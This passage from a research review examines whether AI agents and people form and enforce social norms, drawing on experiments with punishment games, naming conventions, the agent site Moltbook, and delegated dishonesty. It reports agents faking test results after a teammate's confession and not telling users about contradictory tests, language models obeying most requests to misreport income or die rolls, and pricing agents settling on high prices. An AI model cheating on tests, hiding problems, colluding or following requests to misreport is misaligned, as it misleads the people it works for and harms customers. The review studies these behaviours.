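| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

*Scores with fine-tuned bad agents, except in the last column. Source: Ye and Steinhardt.*

The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. When it and the simplest rule removed the same share of violators, it wrongly removed about half as many compliant agents. Removing false reporters did better in five of the six cases where a prompt hinted at or openly encouraged abuse of the reports, but a platform rarely knows in advance what kind of attacker it will face.

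These results have limits. Real agents are not simply good or bad, and the experiment didn't test whether a clever attacker could fool the small model that checks reports. Agents saw a list of those banned but didn't learn whose reports had failed, so a liar had little chance to discover that lying no longer worked. The mechanism removed offenders, but the experiment provides little evidence that it would deter them.

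An agent that watches others for cheating also has to resist joining in. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how current models behave when a teammate says it has cheated. In each of 420 four-agent teams, three agents ran on the same model and the fourth followed a script. Each of the three got a coding task with one faulty test that honest code couldn't pass. In a third of the teams, the scripted agent said it had faked its own result and added that "Everyone does it". In another third, it said it had left the faulty test failing and had explained this in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

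Across all seven models, 66% of the agents cheated on their own task after a confession, 63% after silence and 56% after the honest message. The researchers told half of the teams that a human auditor read the chat, and those teams broke the rule against discussing their tasks there about twice as often as the others. In earlier work by Ozer and a colleague, agents often recognised that a test contradicted their instructions but didn't tell the user. Cheating rates in that work ranged from 0% to 100% across models, so how far agents can be trusted to monitor one another may depend heavily on which models a market's traders use.

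### Paying to punish

Ye and Steinhardt's agents could file a report at no upfront cost, but agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had to pay to sanction one another. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a common-fund game. Each round, an agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and split it equally within the group. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from another member.

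Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in the earlier experiment that inspired the design (18.3). The lowest contributions came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, contributed 5.4 tokens and chose the sanctioning group 28% of the time. Its explanation was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The other reasoning models averaged between 9.2 and 12.6. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and two of the reasoning models were tested in only one run.

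People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Rewards may be a gentler way to keep order, but it's hard to be sure they worked. None of the conventional models' agents contributed 5 tokens or less, so there was hardly anyone to punish. These agents might have contributed just as much if they couldn't reward or punish each other, and the experiment can't show what they would do about a determined cheat.

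Punishment may not work on agents even when they use it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds with and without the option to punish, using six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5. Among people, the option raises the average final-round contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. Among the agents, it lowered the average by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, depending on the model's size.

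One reason is that the agents often punished the wrong members. In three of the six sizes, those who contributed more received more punishment. People do this too, much more in some societies than in others. But the largest version mostly punished low contributors, and its contributions still fell from 8.0 to 7.5. Teo's other findings suggest that the agents don't adjust to punishment because they don't adjust to what happened in the previous round. People give less from round to round as they watch others free-ride, whereas the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose.

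The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Without punishment they ended at 8 to 16 tokens, so none had room to gain much more than 12, and one model size could have gained only about 4. Teo's software also recorded any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish. The models are also small and far weaker than those companies now sell as agents. The result shows that a sanction that works on people can fail on software, but it doesn't show that the same sanction will fail on the agents of 2026.

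### Outrage at 16 to 14

In other experiments, agents punished readily. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents, built from four models, with 1,159 adults. Each agent or adult observed one person dividing 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up some of them, as many as 9 depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

People punished more often when the division was less equal, and less often when they had to give up more points to do it. The agents' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high however unequal it became. The number of points they had to give up generally affected agents less than people, and GPT-3.5, the oldest model, punished more often when it had to give up more. At the extreme, an agent could give up 9 points to destroy 16 because somebody had kept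 one point more than half. A bakery's purchasing agent that behaved this way would drop a wholesaler over a sack that was a few grams light.

Liu and colleagues also found that agents punished more when they first had to say how they felt. This finding is relevant to one explanation for punishment in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, that humans have a taste for punishing wrongdoers. A model trained on human writing can apparently reproduce some of anger's effects, though the agents' answers don't show that they feel anything.

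*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) reports the same severity in GPT-4o. A bystander could spend $2 to take $6 from someone who had shared nothing. When the agents had no individual personalities, all of them paid to punish. When the researchers gave them personalities, only some paid. Fewer paid when nobody would find out, but many still did, so concern for reputation doesn't fully explain the punishment.

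### Punishing those who look away

AI agents, like people, have an incentive to leave punishment to others when punishing uses up their own resources, a problem called second-order free-riding. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes a remedy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm, under which members of a group also punish anyone who fails to punish. But *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) points out that somebody then has to punish those who neglect that duty, and so on without end.

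Groups of language-model agents can develop metanorms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Ilya Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents came to punish those who let defectors off. When the agents' prompts made them very bold and vengeful, however, two of ten runs ended with nearly everyone cheating. The agents then punished those who punished cheats, apparently because they saw punishment as "behavior that disrupted order". Punishment had begun to protect a norm of cheating, much as Chicago's floor traders ostracised colleagues who obeyed the exchange's rules.

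A platform could instead pay agents to enforce norms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes whistleblower agents that collect a bounty when an overseer confirms a report. The bounty compensates agents for enforcing norms, but it also gives them another reason to accuse others, so the scheme needs checks at least as good as Ye and Steinhardt's.

A good reputation could also reward agents for enforcing norms. In a human study that Cross and colleagues reproduced, people trusted a stranger more after seeing the stranger punish selfishness at a personal cost. GPT-4o agents did this only when a prompt asked them to consider what kind of person they were dealing with, and they then sent 22% more money to punishers than to others. Without that prompt, they treated both alike, so punishers gained nothing from upholding the norm.

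Agents seem to avoid the problem when they write their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents deliberated about how to govern their group. They proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose. They never proposed that one agent give something up to punish another, although an automated search for good rules did find that option. People also tend to prefer leaving punishment to an authority when they aren't sure who cheated.

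An agent with authority over others also needs oversight. In the game in *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), one agent leads the group and can fine the other members, but nobody can fine the leader.

It may be better to make cheating impossible where that can be done. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 agents that each produced one good and needed two others. They told the agents that they owed one another nothing. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements, including public reputation scores, contracts and sanctions that agents could pay for. Mediation, in which traders hand a deal to neutral software that carries out both sides of it, worked best. The most effective attack Ng and Shen could devise reduced honest agents' gains by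 13.3%, but trade continued. Like a futures exchange's clearinghouse, which does much the same job, the software works only for promises that somebody can specify in advance.

### Why the results conflict

Some models hardly punished in these experiments, and others punished almost everyone. Models also differed in a giving game that Anagnou and Salge describe, run by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes. In each group, twelve agents decided how much to donate to one another, and the better-performing half then passed advice on to the next group. Over ten generations, donations rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. When agents could also pay to punish, the Claude agents did so sparingly and ended up somewhat richer, while agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they became poorer.

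But the same model can behave in opposite ways in different experiments. GPT-4o almost never punished in Guzman Piedrahita's common-fund game and always punished in Cross's basic version. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 20 rewards for every punishment in Guzman Piedrahita's game, yet in Liu's study it punished more readily than people did. The choices available to the agents probably explain much of this. In Guzman Piedrahita's game, agents could reward as well as punish, and most of the others were cooperating. Liu's and Cross's agents had just seen somebody act selfishly and could only punish or do nothing.

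Small changes to a prompt matter too. Adding a question about feelings made Liu's agents harsher, and adding a paragraph describing a personality ended the unanimous punishment in Cross's study. When Cross and colleagues had agents play Feinberg's gossip game, the agents reproduced most of the human results only after a prompt asked for the best long-term strategy. An agent working for a real company will have a long prompt about its business, and nobody knows which of these groups of agents it would resemble.

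Another difficulty is that these games appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may recognise one and repeat the answer it has read. Anagnou and Salge add that experimenters usually tell agents the payoff of each choice, so the results largely follow from the payoffs. A purchasing agent in a real firm might have only an instruction to get a good deal and a trained habit of being helpful to whoever it is talking to. A payoff table doesn't show which of these would influence its behaviour more.

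Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to avoid this problem by hiding the payoffs. Their agents fished a shared stock, could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and had to learn from experience what each choice led to. When the stock regrew quickly, groups using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while groups using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. It doesn't refute Guzman Piedrahita's finding, because the models and the game were both different, but it suggests that o1-mini may have been reproducing the textbook solution to a well-known problem.

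Experimenters should also watch what agents do after a sanction, not what they say. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise and promise to improve and then carry on as before. An agent loses nothing by apologising, whereas a person who apologises in front of colleagues has at least been embarrassed and may hesitate before breaking the norm again.

### Whose idea of a wrong?

AI judges disagreed about which of Ye and Steinhardt's agents had broken the rules, even though the agents had the rules in writing. In the chatbot setting, the model that decided which agents were violators and a more capable model disagreed on 170 of 887 agents, or 19%. In all three settings, the first model missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the more capable model found. This much disagreement would weaken a sanction, as it did with the hidden fee.

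Most norms aren't written down, and a model's version of them can differ from people's. The adults in Liu's study treated a 16–14 split as less serious than a 20–10 split, but the agents punished both about equally. If agents like these policed a market for people, they would enforce a stricter norm than the one people hold and punish traders for breaches that the traders' own customers would have let pass.

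Enforcers also have to know who is entitled to object. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) argues that a model may correctly identify a wrong but not who should react to it, how strongly, and in what kind of relationship. A friend can tease someone for arriving late to dinner, but the same remark from a waiter would be rude. The study tests models by comparing their predictions with people's judgments of everyday incidents described on Reddit. A model could match those judgments and still be wrong about a village or trade with different expectations.

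Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages. Within a village, almost all landowners and sharecroppers divided the harvest on the same terms. Terms differed between villages, even where soil, rainfall and farm size were similar. A landowner who took the share that was customary ten miles away could be cheating by local standards. An agent trained on writing from everywhere might have learned all the usual divisions, but it couldn't identify which one counted as fair in a particular village unless somebody told it.

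The community could decide and pass its decision on to the agents, the role Hadfield and Weingast give to a classification institution. Gupta's simulations offer some support for this. When agents could neither vote on a common rule nor learn from more successful neighbours, their groups lasted 16 rounds on average. With the vote alone they lasted 27, and groups that had started out selfish lasted 38. But the agents in that experiment voted on rules for themselves. In a market that serves people, the voters would have to include the people whose norms the agents are supposed to enforce.

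## Can shared expectations hold among AI agents?

Agents can vote for a rule, as Gupta's did, without expecting one another to follow it or to think it ought to be followed. In an open market, they would have to form Bicchieri's two expectations by watching other agents. Otherwise, they could enforce only rules that somebody had written down for them.

### Acting alike and expecting alike

Two copies of a model often act alike for the same reason two calculators give the same answer. If every seller's agent describes its goods honestly because one developer trained them all that way, an observer might mistake a shared habit for a norm. The difference would appear if some agents started cheating. Agents with a trained habit of honesty might stay honest anyway, whereas agents that were honest only because they expected honesty from others would stop.

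Researchers can test whether an agent responds to its expectations of others without deciding whether it really believes anything. They can test whether it responds to what it expects others to do by changing what it sees them doing and checking whether it follows. They can test whether it responds to what it expects others to think by keeping the others' behavior the same and changing only how those others would react.

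Anagnou and Salge describe experiments of both kinds. Zhu and colleagues gave models questions they had answered correctly on their own, along with a transcript in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer, and the models often switched to it. Bito and colleagues had models vote on questions with no right answer after hearing peers argue for the other option. Five of the six models gave in more often when the peers had some leverage over them, for instance when the ballot carried the model's name or when the model would keep working with the same peers.

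So models respond both to what others do and to what others might think of them. But the peers in Zhu's experiment were only lines of text in a prompt and couldn't react. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the models were reproducing a human tendency from their training text, a tendency that no group of agents had enforced.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes experiments in which agents learned from each other's real choices. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs, and each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing its partner's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five games. The prompt never mentioned a larger group, so they had no reason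 to seek agreement beyond the current pair.

At first most pairs failed to match, and several letters were about equally common. Then one letter became more common until every agent used it. This happened with all four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and it took at most about 15 rounds with all but the oldest Llama. Groups as large as 200 also reached agreement.

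The winning letter depended on more than luck. When agents running on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, groups tended to settle on M. In their first game, the agents picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to half over 10,000 trials to indicate a preference. The imbalance appeared in the third game, among agents that had already failed twice. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing agents individually with empty memories would not have revealed this imbalance.

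Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to convert a settled group. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Among agents it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. The 2% figure comes from groups of 48, so a single such agent could be enough. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any added agents. If agents' market customs were this fragile, someone could change them with a handful of fake identities, though a real custom may be harder to change than a choice between two letters.

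Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the game from their training data. They showed a similar prompt to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a choice that has just worked. In a *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that this knowledge doesn't determine which letter to choose. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Recall from training data also wouldn't explain why agents abandon an established letter when a few others persist with a different one. The reply is persuasive about the group's bias and the reversals, but less so about agreement itself, which isn't surprising among agents that repeat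 successes and switch after failures.

### When the outcome is fixed in advance

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the size of a group affects which word its agents agree on. Running thousands of language models would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and had simple simulated agents follow those probabilities. When the agents followed GPT-4o's probabilities for "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the groups got larger. Past a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

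The choice of model mattered as much as group size. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents had almost the same leanings across all four models. If most agents in a market ran on one company's model, some of the market's customs might depend on that model and could change when the company released a new version.

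Newer models still tend to follow the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's chance of adopting an opinion depends on the share of its group that holds it. For three models, including GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500 agents.

All of this concerns conventions. An agent in the naming game gains nothing by choosing a letter that doesn't match, just as a driver gains nothing by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right. Flour traders' agents could probably settle in the same way on whether to quote weights in pounds or kilograms. But a seller's agent can gain by underfilling the sack, a kind of temptation that agents in the naming game never faced.

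### Complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Agents can post, comment, vote and form communities. They had many chances to misbehave, and no experimenter set the payoffs. Most researchers who looked for norms there studied the site's first weeks, and they reached different conclusions.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to make another agent act. Warnings made up a larger share of the replies to these posts than to other posts, which Manik and Wang see as the beginnings of social regulation. But they sorted posts and replies by keywords. A post counted if it contained wording such as "should", "run" or "how to", whether or not it suggested anything dangerous, and a reply counted as a warning if it contained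 wording such as "unsafe" or "risky". Technical advice leads to talk of risks, so part of the difference may come from the subject matter. They also couldn't see whether any agent followed the instructions or was deterred by the warnings.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a clearer offence. In February, posts that did nothing but create units of a crypto token flooded the site. On February 9, there were 356,389 of them, or 96% of that day's posts. Among 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 90 where agents discussed the flood in ordinary language. At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that the token posts had reached, and in 30 of the 60 that they had not.

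Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints from those 30 untouched communities as enforcement across community boundaries, much like punishment by a bystander. But the agents may not have been bystanders, since one complained that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", which suggests that token posts reached agents through their feeds even when their communities were untouched. A community also needed only one complaint to be counted. The researchers found 305 complaints in these communities, compared with nearly 600,000 token posts across the site.

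Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Only 1,084 comments had received a downvote. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and more than 3 million upvotes, so downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes, compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit. Interaction between agents was mutual in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 30–60% in many human communities, so few agents had a continuing relationship that they could lose by behaving badly.

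### Objecting without punishing

These findings are compatible, because agents can complain about a breach without doing anything to the offender. As Zerhoudi and colleagues explain, an agent on Moltbook downloads a checklist from the site every half hour and works through it. The checklist included reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post, so an agent that saw spam or a suspicious command could object as part of its routine. Voting wasn't on the list until about March 1, although a separate reference file encouraged it.

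An objection by itself also cost the offender nothing, unlike exclusion in Feinberg's gossip experiment. On Moltbook, the ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Scripts probably produced most of the token posts, and a script that only posts would never have read the complaints.

The warnings may come from training rather than from expectations about other agents. A model trained to be careful with unknown code might give the same warning to a person in a private chat. Researchers could test this by showing the same posts to agents that have been told nobody else will read their replies.

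Agents responded much more to changes in Moltbook's rules and checklist than to one another. On February 8, the site began limiting new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work, but that soft guidance is ineffective at least until it becomes a step in the checklist.

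The evidence for the last part is mixed. When a revised checklist told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, though the researchers had just four days of data after the change. The same revision told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48%. That instruction didn't set a hard limit, so an instruction's place in the checklist may matter more than how strict it is.

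An agent that follows a checklist isn't relying on other agents to follow it too. Moltbook could change how thousands of agents behaved by editing one file. That makes the site easier to govern than a human community, but it also means good behaviour depends on whoever writes the file.

### Agents or their owners?

Some of the objections may have come from people. 10a Labs's *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that people can also post in bulk through agents' accounts. An agent that complains about spam may be expressing its owner's view of how others should behave. Its complaint would still help enforce a norm, but one held by people.

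In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. Agents on Moltbook normally wake at regular intervals, so evenly spaced posts suggest that an agent is running by itself, and uneven ones suggest that a person is prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. After a two-day shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, the irregular accounts came back first, as one would expect if people were watching them closely.

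However, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts had irregular timing, which they took as a sign of automation. These accounts often acted several times within a second and then fell silent, which no person typing could do. The results don't directly conflict with Li's, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments as well as posts, while Li timed only posts. But irregular timing can't be a reliable sign of a human if scripts produce it too.

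Even the number of people behind Moltbook's agents is uncertain. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with one agent each. They infer that Moltbook had no bot farms, but one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had no biography and only the default picture. If one person ran many of the agents that complained, the complaints would show little about what agents in general expect of each other.

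### High prices that nobody agreed on

Agents can also coordinate well in ways that harm others, sometimes without anyone planning it. According to Baronchelli, a swarm of agents organised itself inside an evaluation environment in the summer of 2026.

The simulated market of pricing algorithms that Baronchelli cites, from an experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, also involved real sanctions. According to Anagnou and Salge, whenever a seller cut its price, the algorithms punished it with a temporary price war.

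The threat of a price war can deter undercutting because the condition g ≤ p × L applies to sellers who keep prices high as much as to honest traders. Suppose two mills each sell 50 sacks of flour a week for $12, and each sack costs them $10. Each mill earns $100 a week. If one cuts its price to $11.90 and wins all the customers, it earns $190 that week, $90 more than before. The other mill then sells at cost for a week, so neither earns anything. With a discount factor of 0.95, losing $100 next week is like losing $95 today, which is more than the $90 gain. Since prices are public, p is 1, and neither mill has a reason to undercut the other. The bakers who buy the flour pay $200 a week more than they would if competition had brought the price down to cost. A market in which agents reliably hold one another to a rule can therefore be worse for people than a disorderly one.

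Baronchelli reports that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that agents built on language models set prices above the competitive level, and that small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how high the prices went. A shop owner could write a sensible-sounding prompt and unknowingly help to overcharge customers.

Agents that merely share a preference can also disadvantage outsiders. Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between comparable products, academic papers and films, using descriptions written by people or by language models. The models favoured the machine-written descriptions more than human judges did. If agents come to screen offers and applications, people may have to use a model to write theirs in order to be considered equally.

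### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that researchers could apply to any of these groups without knowing what goes on inside a model. First, the agents' behaviour must become more alike. Second, that likeness should disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another, unless the group enforced it earlier and it has since become a habit. Third, when researchers run the same group many times under similar conditions, it should sometimes settle on a different rule.

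The last requirement excludes behaviour that the situation forces on everyone. High-frequency traders, for example, all try to be as fast as current technology allows. They affect one another's profits, but every market of this design ends in the same race, and no firm can punish another for being fast. Calvano's algorithms, by contrast, reached different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings, and they punished each other with price wars. The algorithms come closer to meeting all three requirements than anything researchers have found on Moltbook.

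The naming game also passes this test in small groups, and agents lose points when they don't match, so Anagnou and Salge call its result a norm. By Bicchieri's definition it is still a convention, because no agent is tempted to deviate. Even by Anagnou and Salge's definition, the result is not a norm in groups so large that they always settle on the same word.

Their main criticism, that experimenters supply the payoffs, applies here too. The naming game can show that agents can sustain a shared rule, but not which rules they would form for themselves. Agents may also bring concerns of their own from training. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents in their simulation no score and told them only that an agent whose energy ran out would die and leave the world. GPT-4o agents carried out a task only 33% of the time when it meant crossing a deadly zone. If agents generally act as if removal were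 bad for them, the threat of exclusion might influence them even when nobody has attached points to it.

Anagnou and Salge suggest testing this on working systems. Researchers could use the logs of a real agent market to reconstruct its state at some moment, then run it forward with and without the agents' ways of affecting one another. If the agents traded just as honestly when they could no longer refuse to trade with cheats, their honesty would probably come from training or instructions. On Moltbook, removing the downvote button would probably change very little, because agents hardly ever used it.

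## Do people keep their norms when dealing with or through AI?

People might behave badly even if AI agents always behaved well. They will deal with other people's agents, use their own agents to act for them, and judge colleagues who let AI do their work. In each case, they may feel less bound by norms they would keep with a person, and this habit could then spread to dealings that don't involve AI.

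### Taking advantage of a helpful machine

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had 403 Americans each play a trust game once for real money. The first player could end the game immediately, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then share, so that each got 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Some participants played with a human and others with an AI that the researchers had set to cooperate as often as people did.

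Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% shared with a human but only 34% with an AI. Before learning what their partner had done, players expected at least as much trust from an AI as from a human, with 83% predicting that an AI would trust them and 79% predicting that a human would. In a prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI.

The players apparently wanted the extra money more than they wanted to beat a machine. The researchers tested this with a game in which a player who defected on a cooperator earned 50 points instead of 100 but finished ahead, because the partner got nothing. In this game, 80% cooperated with an AI and 86% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

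The second players still had what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, since they expected cooperation, but they didn't apply the norm to an AI, much as the favela residents she describes do not punish theft from outsiders. Players who exploited a human felt guilty, while those who exploited an AI did not.

Keeping an AI's points may be sensible rather than unkind, because an AI has no use for them. The instructions mentioned "the points that both you and the AI can earn" but no person who would lose them. An agent that orders flour for a baker, however, acts for a person. The experiment did not test whether people would restrain themselves for the baker's sake or forget about the baker when they deal only with software.

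The result also varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, gave the same games to 600 people in Japan. Of the second players, 56% shared with an AI and 66% with a human, a gap that could be due to chance, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was almost identical with both kinds of partner. The sample was too small, however, to rule out a modest tendency to exploit AI. Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The American figures come from the 2021 study, so the American result was not retested. Both sets of players took part before ChatGPT existed.

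Experiments have repeatedly found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, according to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026). In one experiment it describes, by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned they were bots. That gives the owner of an honest agent a reason to hide that the agent is a bot, as do the advertising industry's rules on bots. Makovi and colleagues found that rewards and punishments help people overcome their reluctance to cooperate with partners they believe are machines, so sanctions can partly replace the guilt that encourages cooperation between people.

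### Profit without asking for a lie

People can also avoid telling a lie themselves by having an agent tell it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed 597 people ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how people instructed it.

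| Who reported, and how | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | Write down the false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose examples in which reports exceeded the rolls | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Turn a dial from accuracy towards profit | About 15% |

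In a second experiment people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the percentages hardly changed.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who instructs a program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 has composed the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" has only asked for more money and left the program to work out which numbers to falsify. The person who turns the dial collects the same 60 cents and can still believe they never asked for a lie. Asking an agent to bargain hard, as some people did in Project Deal, similarly leaves it to work out the means.

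The scoring may exaggerate the drop to 15%, because the dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead. Some people may also have taken the profit setting as permission to cheat, since the researchers had provided it. A company selling agents could give the same impression.

This discomfort belongs in the condition for honest dealing. If m is the amount of money it would take to overcome a person's reluctance to cheat, cheating does not pay as long as

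g ≤ p × L + m.

Suppose the trader with the $1,900 reputation has an m of $200. If half of all breaches come to light, the trader will turn down gains from a breach up to a limit of $950 + $200 = $1,150. If agents do the dealing and p falls to 0.02, the limit drops to $38 + $200 = $238, most of which is the trader's own reluctance. If the trader can also give an agent a vague goal and feel no discomfort, the limit falls to $38. The $200 is invented, but the example shows why vague delegation does the most harm where other people are least likely to notice a breach.

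When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task in words, as most people do with language models, about a quarter asked for some cheating. They asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. In a tax task, participants owed 35% of their earnings to the Red Cross. They wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machine agents 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference.

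Human and AI agents differed far more. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing lost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the principal's instructions worked best at stopping the models. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more often. Even closely related models can differ a lot, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did in the simulated second-hand market.

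A clerk asked to falsify a tax return may refuse and tell someone about the request, but an obedient program will do neither. Köbis and colleagues point out, however, that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A written order to lie would be damning, but an order to maximise profit proves very little.

Reputation may not help either if principals want a dishonest agent. In another study, participants could look at agents' past die-roll reports before choosing one, and they preferred agents that had cheated. They were also more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A public record of an agent's conduct would warn the people it deals with, but it would also help principals find a dishonest agent.

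Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game in which group members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough between them, and found that delegating encouraged them to act in the group's interest. People may also be less keen to delegate than the dial results suggest. After trying the die-roll task both ways, 74% of Köbis's participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

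### Punishing people who use AI

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, found that people would give up money to punish others for using a language model, which suggests they have not lost the will to enforce norms. Workers were first paid 20 pence per correct answer to count emojis in five picture grids. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right. Then 491 people in Britain, who had 40 pence each, could spend some of it to reduce the £1 bonus of workers who had got everything right. Each penny they spent removed five pence from the bonus and earned them nothing.

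Punishment rose steadily with the worker's use of the model. People destroyed an average of 10% of the bonus when the worker had no access to the model, 14% when the worker had used it once and 36% when the worker had used it for all five grids. Even in the last case, half of them destroyed 20% or less, so a minority of harsh punishers raised the average.

The researchers had offered the button openly, and using it harmed nobody. Participants seem to have been enforcing a norm that people should earn their pay by effort. That norm suits emoji counting, which has little purpose beyond the effort, better than translation or repair work, where the customer mainly cares about the result. People who often used language models themselves punished heavy use less severely, so the norm may weaken as use spreads.

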